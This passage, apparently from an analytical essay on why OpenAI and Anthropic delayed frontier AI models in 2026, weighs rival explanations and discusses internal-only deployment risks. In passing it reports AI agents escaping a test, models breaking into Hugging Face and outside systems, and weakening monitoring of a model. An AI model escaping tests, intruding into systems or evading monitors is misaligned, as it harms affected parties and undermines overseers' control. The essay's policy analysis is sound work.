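An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. The Anthropic spokesperson also mentioned delays to pretraining six days before Amodei announced them.

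All of Mills's sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are a small part of two large workforces, so "many employees" could mean very different numbers. But staff who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet, so it is more significant that this many spoke. Some of what they said also matches the public record. OpenAI itself reported the decline in how well it could monitor Astra, and its agents had escaped from a test in July.

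### Why keeping a model inside does not make it safe

Restricting a model to internal use removes one large risk, because the public can't reach the model to jailbreak it, but several others remain. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

A model can do damage through its developer's own systems. At least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Employees may give a model access to code and computing clusters that customers can't reach, so a mistake or deliberate evasion by the model inside the company can do more harm than the same behaviour in a chat window.

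Someone could also steal a withheld model, because its weights exist whether or not the company releases it. The thief's copy would have no classifiers or monitoring. According to Constantin, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Fixing that many shows a serious effort, but it also shows that the systems had many problems.

A new model may help to build its successor. If it writes training code and designs experiments, its flaws could affect the next model before anyone notices them. Anthropic has therefore said it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better ones. Nolan reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks significantly more powerful models may need a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. He called the 14-day wait an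 experiment that might be extended.

Fewer outsiders also see an internal model. The US review takes place before trusted partners receive a model, so a model that a company never plans to give them has no scheduled review. Customers and independent researchers can't report problems with a model they have never used. A company that keeps its best model to itself also gains a research advantage that its competitors and the government may know little about.

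### Explanations for the restraint

Companies rarely have a single reason for a costly decision, and the public evidence supports some explanations better than others.

OpenAI's own rules are the best explanation for the start of its slowdown in August. The company had written the Critical threshold 16 months earlier, and it slowed down when it could no longer rule out that Astra had crossed that threshold. The rules explain less about how the slowdown ended, since OpenAI chose the conditions for ending it, and very little about Anthropic's delay.

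Fear of the government probably mattered to both companies. In June Anthropic had lost two products within hours of refusing an informal demand, and OpenAI told the administration about Astra early. But no official is known to have asked for a delay in pretraining, and the US review does not cover that stage. Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, before the White House's voluntary accord recommended similar steps at the end of that month.

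Legal liability gives companies a reason to delay their models and to publicize the delay, which they can use as evidence of care. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei accepts that companies should be liable when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and thinks that obeying a safety law should not protect them. Two weeks before the essay, California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's models had also reached outside systems during tests. However, OpenAI slowed Astra three months before California sued, so the lawsuit did not prompt that delay, though OpenAI could have expected to be sued after the break-in.

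A shortage of computing power could also make a delay convenient, since pretraining uses a huge number of chips that could otherwise serve customers. White House officials believed in April that Anthropic was short of chips. But a shortage would not explain why Anthropic moved more than 100 people away from the teams that build its models.

Competition normally pushes companies to go faster, but a reputation for safety can help a company compete. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. Investors did not seem worried by the announcement. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it. The company had begun trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after what Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest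 AI model over safety concerns*, calls the largest initial public offering on record.

Commercial interest explains Anthropic's November delay less easily than its earlier calls for caution, because the company slowed down alone and gave its competitors six weeks to catch up. Sceptics had already connected those calls with its commercial position. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company urged a slowdown in June only days after filing confidentially for its offering. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. An industry-wide slowdown would help preserve a leader's position.

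The delay is small compared with how much Anthropic has accelerated. An independent monitoring group found in early November that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At that rate, work that once took 52 weeks takes 26, or 32 with the six-week delay.

The stated reason, time for better security and alignment, fits the transfers of staff and the limits on internal use. Concern about reputation and government action may well have made the decision easier. Better evidence would separate the explanations:

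| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The company's own rules | Dated internal reports in which a written threshold triggered the delay |
| Fear of government action | Requests from officials, or a delay that ends when officials are satisfied |
| Legal liability | Internal documents, such as those California may obtain from OpenAI, that discuss lawsuits as a reason to wait |
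| Lack of computing power | Records showing that chips set aside for training went to paying customers |
| Competition | A restart soon after a competitor releases a better model, without the promised improvements |

Anthropic's evaluators might be able to see some of these records. The public would have to rely on a lawsuit, a leak or the company's own account.

### What a voluntary delay can prove

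OpenAI slowed down its best model because of a rule it had written for itself, and it told the public and the government why. Supporters of voluntary frameworks can fairly cite this as evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does. It does not show that such a rule can hold a company back for long, because OpenAI wrote the conditions for continuing and decided that it had met them. A framework is properly tested only when it keeps a model off the market longer than the company's leaders would like.

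Anthropic's delay is weaker support for frameworks, because its leaders were probably more cautious than its policy required. Different leaders, or the same ones under more pressure from shareholders, could follow the same policy and start training on time. Mowshowitz says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, as one would expect of a company guided mainly by judgement.

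A delay can still prove something even if the company can end it at will. Anthropic gave up time it considered valuable, moved senior people away from building models and let outsiders in to watch. Those choices were sacrifices, even though the company can reverse them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could also end the June order whenever he liked, but that doesn't mean the order had no effect.

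The delay shows that Anthropic would give up six weeks when its competitors were at most a few months behind. It is weak evidence of whether the company would give up six months, or wait while a competitor overtook it. January will provide a better test. If Anthropic starts pretraining then, it could publish what it has improved in security and alignment and let METR and the other evaluators say whether they agree. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied, and a second delay would hurt it more than the first.
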